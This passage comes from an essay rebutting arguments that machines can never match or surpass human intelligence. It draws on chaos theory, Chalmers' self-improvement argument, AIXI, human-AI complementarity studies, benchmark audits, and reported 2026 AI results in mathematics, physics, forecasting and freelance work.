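Landgrebe and Smith's remaining reply is that an exact simulation would reproduce "one trajectory of a non-ergodic system", meaning one particular sequence of states, and would not help predict an open environment. This raises the question of whether a machine has to follow the same trajectory as a person to be as good at a task.

Chaos makes it practically impossible to stay on the same trajectory for long. A standard example is the rule

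x → 4x(1 − x)

which turns any number between 0 and 1 into another one. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943 and 0.0225. The rule is deterministic and any pocket calculator can apply it. To see what it does to small errors, write x as sin²(πθ). Then

4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²(πθ) cos²(πθ) = sin²(2πθ)

so each step simply doubles θ, and with it any error in θ. Two starts that differ by one part in ten billion are still close after 20 steps, when the difference has grown about a million times to roughly 0.0001. After 33 steps it has grown about 8.6 billion times and is nearly as large as the whole range, so the two sequences typically part company at around that point. Better measurement helps only a little, because each extra decimal place buys about 3.3 more steps. Someone who wanted to forecast 1,000 steps ahead would need to know the start to about 300 decimal places.

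Yet the two sequences remain alike in how often their values fall within a given range. For almost any start, about 20% of the numbers are below 0.1, another 20% are above 0.9, and only about 6% are between 0.45 and 0.55. If a game gives one point whenever x is above 0.9, both sequences score about 205 points over 1,000 steps, though usually at different steps. A player could therefore match the first sequence's score without knowing where it started.

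An emulation could be as skilled as a person without having the same sequence of thoughts. If Ana had drunk one more cup of coffee this morning, her thoughts this afternoon would have been different, but she would still prove theorems about as well. An emulation's thoughts would soon diverge from hers because no measurement of her brain could be exact enough to prevent it. The emulation might miss some proofs she finds and find others, but if it still scored about 90 on the proofs in the earlier table, it would be as good at them as she is. The same applies to rare achievements. An emulation of Einstein in 1905 might not have discovered relativity that year, but Einstein himself might not have either if the year had begun slightly differently.

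An emulation would respond to an open world much as the brain does, using a rule that produces its next state from its present state and whatever reaches its senses. With a camera and a microphone, it could find out about a closed bridge and look for another way, as a driver would, without having predicted the closure. Landgrebe and Smith write as if the simulation were a recording that could only play back one life. Chalmers replies that if intelligence also requires a body and a culture, engineers can put the system in a robot among other intelligent beings, or simulate the surroundings too, which would take more computation.

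Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond suitably to new situations, which makes this reply hard for them to reject. If brains do this by physical processes alone, an exact simulation of those processes, connected to the same kind of senses and body, would also respond suitably. They could object that nobody will ever build a good enough simulation, but that is again the problem of getting the model, and the openness of the world adds nothing to that objection.

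## From matching people to surpassing them

A machine that works the way a brain does could be as good as a person, but the argument from physics gives no reason to expect it to be better. Showing that a machine could beat everyone requires a further argument, which Chalmers gives in two steps.

In the first, the extension premise, human-level AI leads within decades to what Chalmers calls AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent person:

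1. If there is human-level AI, an extendible method will produce it.
2. If an extendible method produces it, people will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.
4. So if there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI+, unless something keeps people from using their capacity.

An extendible method is one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems, so the second and third steps follow from the definition and the argument depends on the first. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because, as Chalmers points out, getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Emulation may not be extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Emulations could still help, though, because researchers could run them faster, modify them and experiment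 on them. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution seem more likely to qualify, since engineers have improved almost every program they have written.

An opponent could say that people are already as intelligent as anything can be, or that no small change to a mind like ours would improve it. Chalmers, like Aaronson, doubts that people are at a maximum. He adds that designers, unlike evolution, can jump to a different kind of design instead of proceeding by small changes.

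The second step, the amplification premise, goes from AI+ to superintelligence. A machine that designs machines better than people do can design a better one than itself, and so on. This assumes that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be over 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, though they matter less if the aim is only to beat the best human, since a 21% lead would be enough.

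A bigger problem is that a more intelligent machine need not be better at every task. Chalmers restates the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is one thing. If programming is the ability that improves itself, other abilities will improve only if they correlate with it, or with the ability to build systems that have them. Chalmers expects many abilities to do so but calls the strength of the correlation an open question. The two premises therefore support the idea of a machine that is better than people at a great many tasks, but leave open whether it would be better at every task.

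### A thousand copies of an expert

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems over brains, all of which grow as computers improve. A language model can take in several books in seconds. Faster hardware lets a system think faster or explore more possibilities at once. Its working memory can be far larger than a person's, and it can move from one computer to another. Engineers can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and pause or restart the copies. The copies can also directly share what they learn, whereas people have to put it into words first.

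Machines also have disadvantages. Brains may be able to do the same work with less energy. Genewein and colleagues also mention Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate only slowly, so machines without this limit might never form them.

Suppose engineers run 1,000 copies of a system as good as a human expert, each at ten times human speed. In one week, the copies do 10,000 weeks of expert work, or about 190 years. How much this helps depends on the task.

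| Task | One expert | 1,000 copies at ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Find a proof that a program can check, when each week-long attempt has a 1 in 2,000 chance | 0.05% chance of success in a week | 99.3% chance of success in a week |
| Follow a 50-week line of reasoning that nobody can divide up | 50 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Plan an experiment for two weeks, then let cells grow for eight | 10 weeks | a little over 8 weeks |
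| Answer a question that the system always misunderstands | wrong | wrong |

The first row assumes that the attempts are independent, so engineers would have to make the copies try different things. It also relies on a program being able to check the proof. If nobody can check the answers, the copies might vote. If each copy has an independent 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, a majority of the 1,000 is almost certain to be right, but if the chance is 40%, the majority is almost certain to be wrong.

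Shared experience can improve the quality of the work as well as the amount. A doctor who sees 3,000 patients a year will meet a disease that affects one patient in 100,000 about once in 33 years. A thousand copies of an AI system, each with as many patients, would see 30 cases a year. If every copy can learn from all 30, each may become better at recognising the disease than any doctor could become from experience alone.

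Without such learning, as Genewein and colleagues say, running more copies doesn't make any one of them more intelligent. Whether the 1,000 copies count as one machine is partly a matter of definition. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies, but they also compare it with large groups of people. That seems fair, because comparing 1,000 copies with one doctor would show only that a group can get more done than one person.

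### Could strengths and weaknesses level out?

Someone might accept that machines can reach general human ability but deny that they can go much further. In a scenario Fox describes, for every activity at which machines are ahead, such as chess, there is another at which people stay ahead, such as perception. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that it was easier to make computers play board games well than to make them see and move as well as a small child. If that pattern continued, people and machines would be about equal overall.

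Fox replies that this view gets harder to defend each time machines overtake people at another task. It also seems to rely on a scale of intelligence with a mouse at one end and Einstein at the other. Fox quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that the "village idiot" and Einstein are at nearly the same point on a scale of all possible minds. If so, it would be a strange coincidence for progress to stop between them or just beyond.

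A defender could answer that computing hardware will soon reach its physical limits. Fox draws on Bostrom's rough formula, in which the speed of a system's improvement equals the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. Better algorithms can therefore raise intelligence even if the hardware stays the same. But the formula doesn't specify how large the resistance will be for systems as capable as people, and the resistance might rise steeply at that level.

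The main weakness of the levelling-out view is that it doesn't explain why machines would level out. A trade-off could be the reason, but a machine with more resources than a brain may avoid it. Fox's replies make it likely that machines can move well ahead of people overall, but they don't rule out a few domains where machines fall short, and Good's machine has to surpass people in every domain.

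### Limits on any intelligence

Genewein and colleagues expect hard limits or diminishing returns to stop progress eventually, but think this is unlikely to happen near the human level, at least for groups of AI systems. One can check this by looking at how close people are to each limit.

Signals in human nerves reach about 100 metres per second. The physical limit is the speed of light, which is about three million times as fast.

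Energy also limits computation. At body temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Fox cites a rough estimate that a brain performs 10¹⁸ operations per second. Since a brain uses about 20 watts, each operation would take 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, nearly 7,000 times the minimum for one bit. An operation may erase dozens of bits, which would narrow the gap, but brains still seem to use more energy than the minimum.

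As Kelly pointed out, some experiments take time no matter how clever the experimenter is. A machine could still save time by simulating them, where it can do so accurately enough, or by choosing better experiments so that it needs fewer.

In a chaotic system, much more accurate measurements extend a forecast only a little. In an example from *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), making a measurement a million times more accurate lengthens the forecast from 49 seconds to 74. The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning, if at all.

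That conclusion assumes that people are already close to the limit. The paper cites research that puts the limit for local weather forecasts at about 15 or 16 days, but people need computers to forecast anywhere near that far ahead. A slight advantage can also be enough to win most games. The paper estimates that a chess player who finds a better move only 5% of the time, and never makes a worse one, wins 60% to 70% of games.

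The paper's other evidence comes from the chess program Stockfish. In 100 positions, examining about a billion possibilities instead of about eight million made Stockfish no more likely to choose the move found by a four-hour search. Returns clearly diminish, but Stockfish already beats every human when it examines eight million possibilities, so its performance levels off well above the human level.

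People and machines both have to settle for approximate solutions to hard computations, just as neither can play perfect chess, and whichever finds the better approximation performs better.

People do reach the best possible performance on some tasks. No person or machine can guess fair coin tosses correctly more than half the time on average, so a machine can only tie with people at guessing them. Weak dominance requires only a tie on such a task.

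### The best possible agent still loses somewhere

Computer scientists have also tried to define an upper limit on intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent sends actions to an environment, which sends back observations and rewards. In one example, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, always guessing one head is best and wins half the time. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, guessing two heads wins 64% of the time, and an intelligent agent will notice the bias and switch.

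The Legg-Hutter score adds up an agent's success over all environments that a program can simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more.

Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, has the highest possible score. It starts by assuming that every computable environment is possible and that simpler ones are more likely. It updates these probabilities as it observes more, and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No program can carry out the full calculation, so engineers can only approximate AIXI. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) remarks that AIXI's top score is unsurprising, because the score weights environments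 the same way AIXI does when it plans.

An agent with the highest average score can still lose to another agent in some environments. Suppose an agent has two buttons and can press only one, once. In environment L, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right gives nothing. In environment R, the rewards are reversed, and the agent can't tell which environment it is in. If L has a weight of 1/8 and R a weight of 1/16, AIXI presses left. An agent that always presses right has a lower average score but beats AIXI in R.

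*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves a much more general result. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The paper shows that every agent is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, even one that repeats the same action forever. Roughly, whenever two agents act differently, some environment rewards what one of them did and gives the other nothing from then on. Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but this result means that the property does not distinguish AIXI from any other agent.

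So even the theoretical optimum doesn't dominate people, but it doesn't dominate an agent as simple as a thermostat either. As with the no-free-lunch theorem, the result depends on including every conceivable environment, so it doesn't rule out a machine that is best at all the tasks people care about.

For those tasks, AIXI's average may not be the right measure. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents that start out knowing a lot about Earth do better here, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Genewein and colleagues argue that such comparisons should give AIXI the same training data as its rivals, although a specialised system might still beat it on a narrow set of tests.

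The weights are disputed as well. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, to justify them. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter construct a language in which AIXI gives a high probability to an environment that gives no further reward to an agent once it departs from some fixed routine. AIXI then follows the routine, however silly, unless it expects almost no reward from it. By changing the language used for scoring, they can bring AIXI's score as close to the minimum as they like, and any ordinary program's score as close to the maximum. The score is therefore a poor way to determine whether a particular machine surpasses a particular person.

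### Which human does the machine have to beat?

The human side of the comparison can change too. A person with a calculator can do long division as accurately as a machine, though more slowly. Chalmers avoids this problem by fixing the standard at current human abilities and counting people with brain implants as artificial systems. Genewein and colleagues note that without a rule like this, people could in theory match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer.

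More generally, a person who has the same AI can always tie with it by copying its answers, so no machine can strictly beat a person who makes the best possible use of it. But real people don't always use a machine that well, so we can still ask whether they add anything to it.

In chess, people working with computers could once improve on the computers' play. Kasparov played a match in 1998 in which both players could consult a computer, and in 2005 two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters with engines. The amateurs were good at deciding which program to trust in which position. Engines have since become so strong that people can add little. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days for each move, nearly all games now end in draws.

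Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) define it for predictions as the pair making less error than either makes alone. They warn that this standard is only relative, so a poor forecaster with a poor program can meet it.

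Most pairs of a person and an AI don't outperform the better partner working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments and found that pairs scored, on average, 0.23 standard deviations below the better partner. Pairs tended to beat that partner's score when the person was the better one, and to fall below it when the AI was.

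Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. Across 420 papers, people did about half a standard deviation better with AI than without it. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, human-AI pairs did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Pairs that divided the work did better, though the researchers caution that the division may not have caused the improvement.

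A person working with an AI can score higher than the person alone but lower than the AI alone. Suppose the AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the person alone answers 80 correctly. The person then checks the AI's answers and changes ten, correcting three mistakes and replacing seven right answers with wrong ones. Together they score 86.

People often get questions right that an AI gets wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, asked 416 people questions such as whether an AI's answer was deceptive or its plan unsafe. Majority answers from groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for an AI model. On 12.7% of the questions the groups were right and the model was wrong, so someone who always knew which side to believe would have scored 78%.

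Nobody has found a reliable way to do that. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between the two answers, mostly based on how confident each side was. Even the best rule in each set-up scored an average of 0.3 percentage points below the better partner. Showing people the model's suggestions didn't solve the problem either. On questions the model got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when they saw its three candidate answers.

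Shi and colleagues chose tasks because they were hard for AI models, and their participants were online workers, so we can infer little from the results about what the best human could add. A leading mathematician might be much better at noticing errors in a machine's proof, or there might be no errors to correct.

Genewein and colleagues consider defining a system as superintelligent if it does about as well alone as it does with a large group of people helping. They decide against this definition, partly because it could be much harder to meet than their own, and partly because people might still have to direct such a system for its work to be useful to them. The experiments suggest another problem, which is that a system could meet the definition simply because its helpers can't tell when to overrule it, even if they know things it doesn't.

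## What the abilities of AI systems in 2026 show

Several of the impossibility arguments imply something about machines that people can build and test, so how actual AI systems perform can count for or against these arguments.

A single success refutes a claim that no machine can do a particular task. One chess match refuted the claim that no computer would ever beat the world champion. But no number of successes proves that a machine is at least as good as the best human at every task, because there is always another task to try. Suppose testers pick 100 cognitive tasks at random, and a machine matches or beats the best human at all of them. A machine that falls short on 3% of all tasks would have about a 5% chance of a perfect record (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). The testers could be fairly confident that the machine matches or beats the best human on at least 97% of tasks, which might count as "virtually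 all" tasks but not as "every" task.

Nor does one machine's failure at a task show that the next machine will fail at it, let alone that every machine must.

### Scores that mislead in both directions

People usually measure progress in AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Landgrebe and Smith argue that benchmark scores prove much less than many people think. One of their main examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model gets a program and a description of a fault, and has to fix the program so that it passes tests the model can't see.

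OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In most of these cases, the tests rejected repairs that worked. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name not given in the problem's description, so a working repair that used another name would fail.

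The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones its model found difficult. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the whole set. A programmer who solved all the other problems would score about 84%, and the best published score was 80.9%. The flaws therefore made models look worse than they were.

Leaked answers made the AI systems look better. The problems and their official fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. When the auditors gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only a problem's identification number, it reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible.

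Landgrebe and Smith contrast these results with SWE-bench Pro, a newer set whose makers tried to prevent leaks. Leading models at first solved only about 23% of it, though Landgrebe and Smith note that its tasks were also harder. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models then went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited this set too, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. If that is right, solving all the sound tasks would earn only about 70%, so at least about ten of the 80 points must have come from broken tasks. Some of these have tests so lax that an incomplete repair passes.

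Landgrebe and Smith also say that AI-written code causes outages and high maintenance costs because models don't account for how a whole system fits together. They grant that it works well if people review it carefully. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the broader complaint.

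Landgrebe and Smith think benchmarks suffer from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Some companies, for example, privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors pick the better of two anonymous answers, and published only the best result. If 20 versions are equally good and luck shifts each one's rating with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be almost 19 points too high.

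This criticism of benchmarks is largely right, but Landgrebe and Smith admit that it doesn't establish their own thesis, since a faulty test can't show that an ability is missing. They also predict that machines will fail if testers keep replacing the problems and keep them out of the training data, because machines can't "cope with token sequences that are absent from their training material".

Taken literally, the prediction is false, because models routinely answer questions that nobody has worded in quite the same way before. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, and any training set contains only a minute fraction of them. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean problems that require something the training material doesn't supply. The clearest test is a problem that nobody had solved when engineers trained the model.

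### What a decoy can do

Van Rooij and Guest raise a different doubt, calling current AI systems "decoys" because they look like the real thing from outside but don't work like it. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2025) rejects "correlationism", the practice of validating a system by how closely its output matches human data. Guest describes AI as a relationship in which an artefact appears to take over some human mental work, often while hiding the work of other people.

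A decoy can still do a task well. One of Guest's examples is an electronic calculator, which a table in the paper lists as "better" than an adult doing arithmetic unaided. The decoy claim has two testable implications for performance. AI systems shouldn't be reliable across many domains, and people may be doing some of the work credited to machines.

### Problems with no answer to leak

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, implies that a standard estimate of the number of primes is very accurate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate can't be off by more than about 1.1 million. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He wrote it up in Lean, a programming language in which a computer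 can check every step. The proof has 17 million lines, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

Nobody could read the whole proof, but computers checked it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's main mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the vetted statement. Several independent programs then checked the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that all 175,187 modules compile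 and that the main theorems need only Lean's three standard axioms.

Claude can't have copied the proof from its training data, because no proof existed. It would also be hard to argue that people singled out this problem afterwards because it happened to suit machines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's comment that this was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Shortly before the announcement, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected a proof around 2035, and as recently as July they had expected one in the 2040s.

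Guest's point about hidden human work applies here, because a leading mathematician, Alpöge, found the proof together with Claude. He planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude towards the full problem, where they might work again. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me". Claude supplied ideas he had not expected, including one about how long to make a chain of operations in the argument, which he thought would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

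Another result came from an internal OpenAI model, which disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. With four points, the answer is five of the six pairs, when the points form two equilateral triangles that share a side. He conjectured that for large n the number grows barely faster than n, and more slowly than n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the model's proof. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) points out that in some other cases the people who prompted the AI had no formal mathematical expertise, so they can hardly have supplied the key ideas.

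Landgrebe and Smith could reply, as they did about Go, that mathematics is a closed world with fixed rules. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a proof demonstrates general intelligence, but it doesn't defend the prediction about material absent from training, because these proofs were new to everyone.

### Unpublished physics

Famous proofs don't show how often a machine succeeds, so Chandra and colleagues asked physicists for 50 unpublished problems of the sort that come up in current research. Contributors often took a calculation from a recent paper and changed it. One problem adapts a published black hole calculation from five dimensions to four, which took one of the original researchers about a day. Nearly every answer is a number or list of numbers that would be hard to guess.

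OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, for under $3 each. The researchers first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also had experts regrade models' answers to existing benchmarks, and found that the evaluations were broken and that models were already close to the maximum score on the leading ones.

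Without access to the web, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 still solved 46 problems each, many of which depend on formulas from papers that the models couldn't look up. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature, as Landgrebe and Smith would expect. But as far as anyone knows, the answers weren't in the literature, so the models had to adapt what they remembered, much as a physicist would. Some answers may have leaked, because a few contributors had used AI tools on their own problems. The sample is also small, so with one failure in 50, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to nearly 100%.

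Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, compared familiar and altered physics more directly. They asked five models to derive published results in 63 problems and to work out the consequences of changed theoretical assumptions in another 43. The models solved between 49% and 68% of the problems with published results and between 19% and 74% of the altered ones. If models could only repeat what they had read, all of them should do much worse on the altered problems. The lowest score was much lower on the altered problems, but the highest was higher. The altered problems may have been easier in other ways, so this is only moderate evidence that the best models can handle changed assumptions.

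### Forecasting an open world

Forecasting is a fairer test of Landgrebe and Smith's central claim, because their argument is about open environments that keep changing. It also meets their conditions for a good test, since the questions are always new and nobody can train a model on events that haven't happened yet.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs on Metaculus questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines and which no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026).

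Landgrebe and Smith could rightly say that nobody predicts complex systems well, but they also hold that human brains respond to such systems in a way that machines can't. If so, one would expect professional forecasters to keep a clear lead, and they haven't. A tie between two teams doesn't show that any one program beats the best individual forecaster. Forecasters also only have to estimate probabilities, whereas a person in an emergency has to act. Still, the machines didn't fail a test that is close to the one Landgrebe and Smith asked for.

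### Where machines still fall short

AI systems do much worse at long projects where they must decide for themselves what to do. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) turned 56 research projects by 42 physicists into tasks for 22 models. Each model received a brief like one a supervisor might give a new researcher, and had to read the literature, choose a method, produce numerical results and write a paper. To pass, it needed correct results and a paper that met every requirement the physicist considered essential.

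Each model made 168 attempts, three per project, and none passed more than 46 (27%). The models included GPT-6 Astra, which had done nearly perfectly on Chandra and colleagues' calculations. Physicists who examined its attempts attributed most of the failures to insufficiently rigorous reasoning and a lack of expert intuition, rather than gaps in its knowledge of physics. Chandra and colleagues have a similar impression from their own work, though they can't quantify it. They say current agents aren't adept at replacing a problem that proves too hard with a related one that is easier but still interesting, as a good physicist does.

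A pass rate of 27% is impressive given that contributors reported spending about 270 days on average on the original projects. Most physicists would probably struggle with a project outside their own specialty. But the best human at each task is at least as good as the person who completed the project, and the machines usually did worse than that person.

The Remote Labor Index tests more ordinary work by giving AI systems real freelance projects that a professional has already been paid to do. The score is the percentage of projects on which the AI's result is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), when the best system scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 still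 did worse than the professional on nearly six projects in ten, and that professional may be far from the best in the field. But such a large rise in about a year suggests that the 2.5% score was not a sign of a fundamental barrier.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reports testing six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. This discrepancy supports Landgrebe and Smith's warning about benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and go with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.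 This preference could make it hard for a machine to improve by judging its own work.

Machines also make mistakes on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by a team at Google, has 544 such questions, developed from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the team required correct answers across repeated tries and slightly different versions of the same question, the average fell to 86%. Repetition would hardly change the score of a model that always failed the same few questions, whereas a model with an independent 97% chance on every try would get a question right five times in a row only 86% of the time. So the errors must be spread over many questions, most of which the models usually get right. Problems with visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers.

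These results show that none of the models tested is as good as people at everything. They also partly support van Rooij and Guest, since a system that can do a physicist's calculation but sometimes misreads a simple picture isn't reliable in the way people are. But the failures don't match the impossibility arguments very well. Landgrebe and Smith's argument fits the difficulties with open-ended research, but it doesn't explain why machines match professionals at forecasting politics and economics, which are complex systems, and yet sometimes misread simple pictures.

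### Things that machines would never do

In 1950 Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do. He thought these people were generalising from the machines they had seen, most of which were built for one narrow purpose. The items on his list have since fared very differently from one another.

| What a machine would never do | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Learn from experience | Machines do this, since training a model consists of adjusting it in response to examples and results |
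| Use words properly | Machines do this in ordinary conversation |
| Make mistakes | Machines do this, even on easy questions |
| Do something really new | Machines do this, as the disproof of Erdős's conjecture shows |
| Make someone fall in love with it | Some users of companion chatbots say that it has happened to them |
| Have as much diversity of behaviour as a person | Machines don't do this yet, judging by the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's tests |
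| Fall in love, or enjoy strawberries and cream | Nobody knows, because this depends on whether a machine can have feelings |

Making mistakes is on the list because people thought a machine's perfect arithmetic would reveal that it wasn't human. Turing replied that a machine could make errors on purpose. Language models make many errors without being designed to.

As early as 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She may have been right about that machine, but nobody knew the steps of the disproof of Erdős's conjecture beforehand, so nobody at OpenAI could have ordered a model to carry them out.

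In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program that could beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might tell its opponent that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue refuted this in 1997, since it could do nothing except play chess. Hofstadter's mistake is also a reason to be cautious about impressive AI results, because a task that seems to require general intelligence may not. This could be true of proving theorems as well. The case for generality is stronger for GPT-6 Astra than it was for Deep Blue, because the same model attempted the physics calculations, the research projects and the freelance work, though with very uneven results.

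In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the set of rules that would let a computer turn left across oncoming traffic as a truck driver does. Google was testing self-driving cars on public roads by 2010, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. Levy and Murnane may have been right that nobody could write down all the rules, but engineers had the cars learn much of what they needed from data instead.

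Optimistic predictions about machines have often been wrong too. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. More than sixty years later, the best AI systems can do about two-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

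## What a claim of strict impossibility would have to show

Predictions that machines will never do something have often failed, but a few claims of impossibility have never been refuted. No program solves the halting problem, and nobody has built a perpetual motion machine. These two cases are a good guide to what an argument against human-level or superhuman machines would need.

### Halting and perpetual motion

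In *An impossible program* (1965), the computer scientist Christopher Strachey recalls that Turing once told him a short proof about the halting problem in a railway carriage. For any checker meant to tell which programs stop, one can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the checker's answer, so the checker is wrong about that program.

The proof succeeds partly because the task is exact, requiring the right answer for every program. The proof also doesn't depend on how the checker works, so it applies to every checker, including ones nobody has thought of.

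Turing's theorem rules out a single method that can determine whether any given program will stop, but it still allows us to find the answer for particular programs. For example, a program can search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stop if it finds one. Until November 2026 nobody knew whether that program would stop, and now we know that it will run forever.

The University at Buffalo's announcement of Landgrebe and Smith's book compares AGI to a perpetual motion machine. In a typical design, falling water turns a wheel, which drives a pump that lifts the water back up. A tonne of water that falls ten metres releases about 98,000 joules, and lifting it again takes just as much, so even without friction no energy is left over to grind corn. Inventors have also tried other methods, including weights and magnets, but physicists can reject a design without studying its gears,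 because the conservation of energy applies to every design.

Unlike Turing's proof, this argument depends on a law that rests on experiments and could in principle be wrong. But the law has held in every test, for animals as well as machines. If a horse worked for years without eating, physicists would have to give up the law, and engineers would study how the horse did it.

The comparison between AGI and a machine that does work without using energy fails for two reasons. First, nobody has found anything in nature that does work without using energy, but billions of people have general intelligence, so a law that prevented machines from having it would need an exception for brains. Second, a big enough discovery in mathematics would remove Smith's barriers to AGI, while the conservation of energy doesn't depend on how much mathematics people know.

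### A correct theorem and a wrong conclusion

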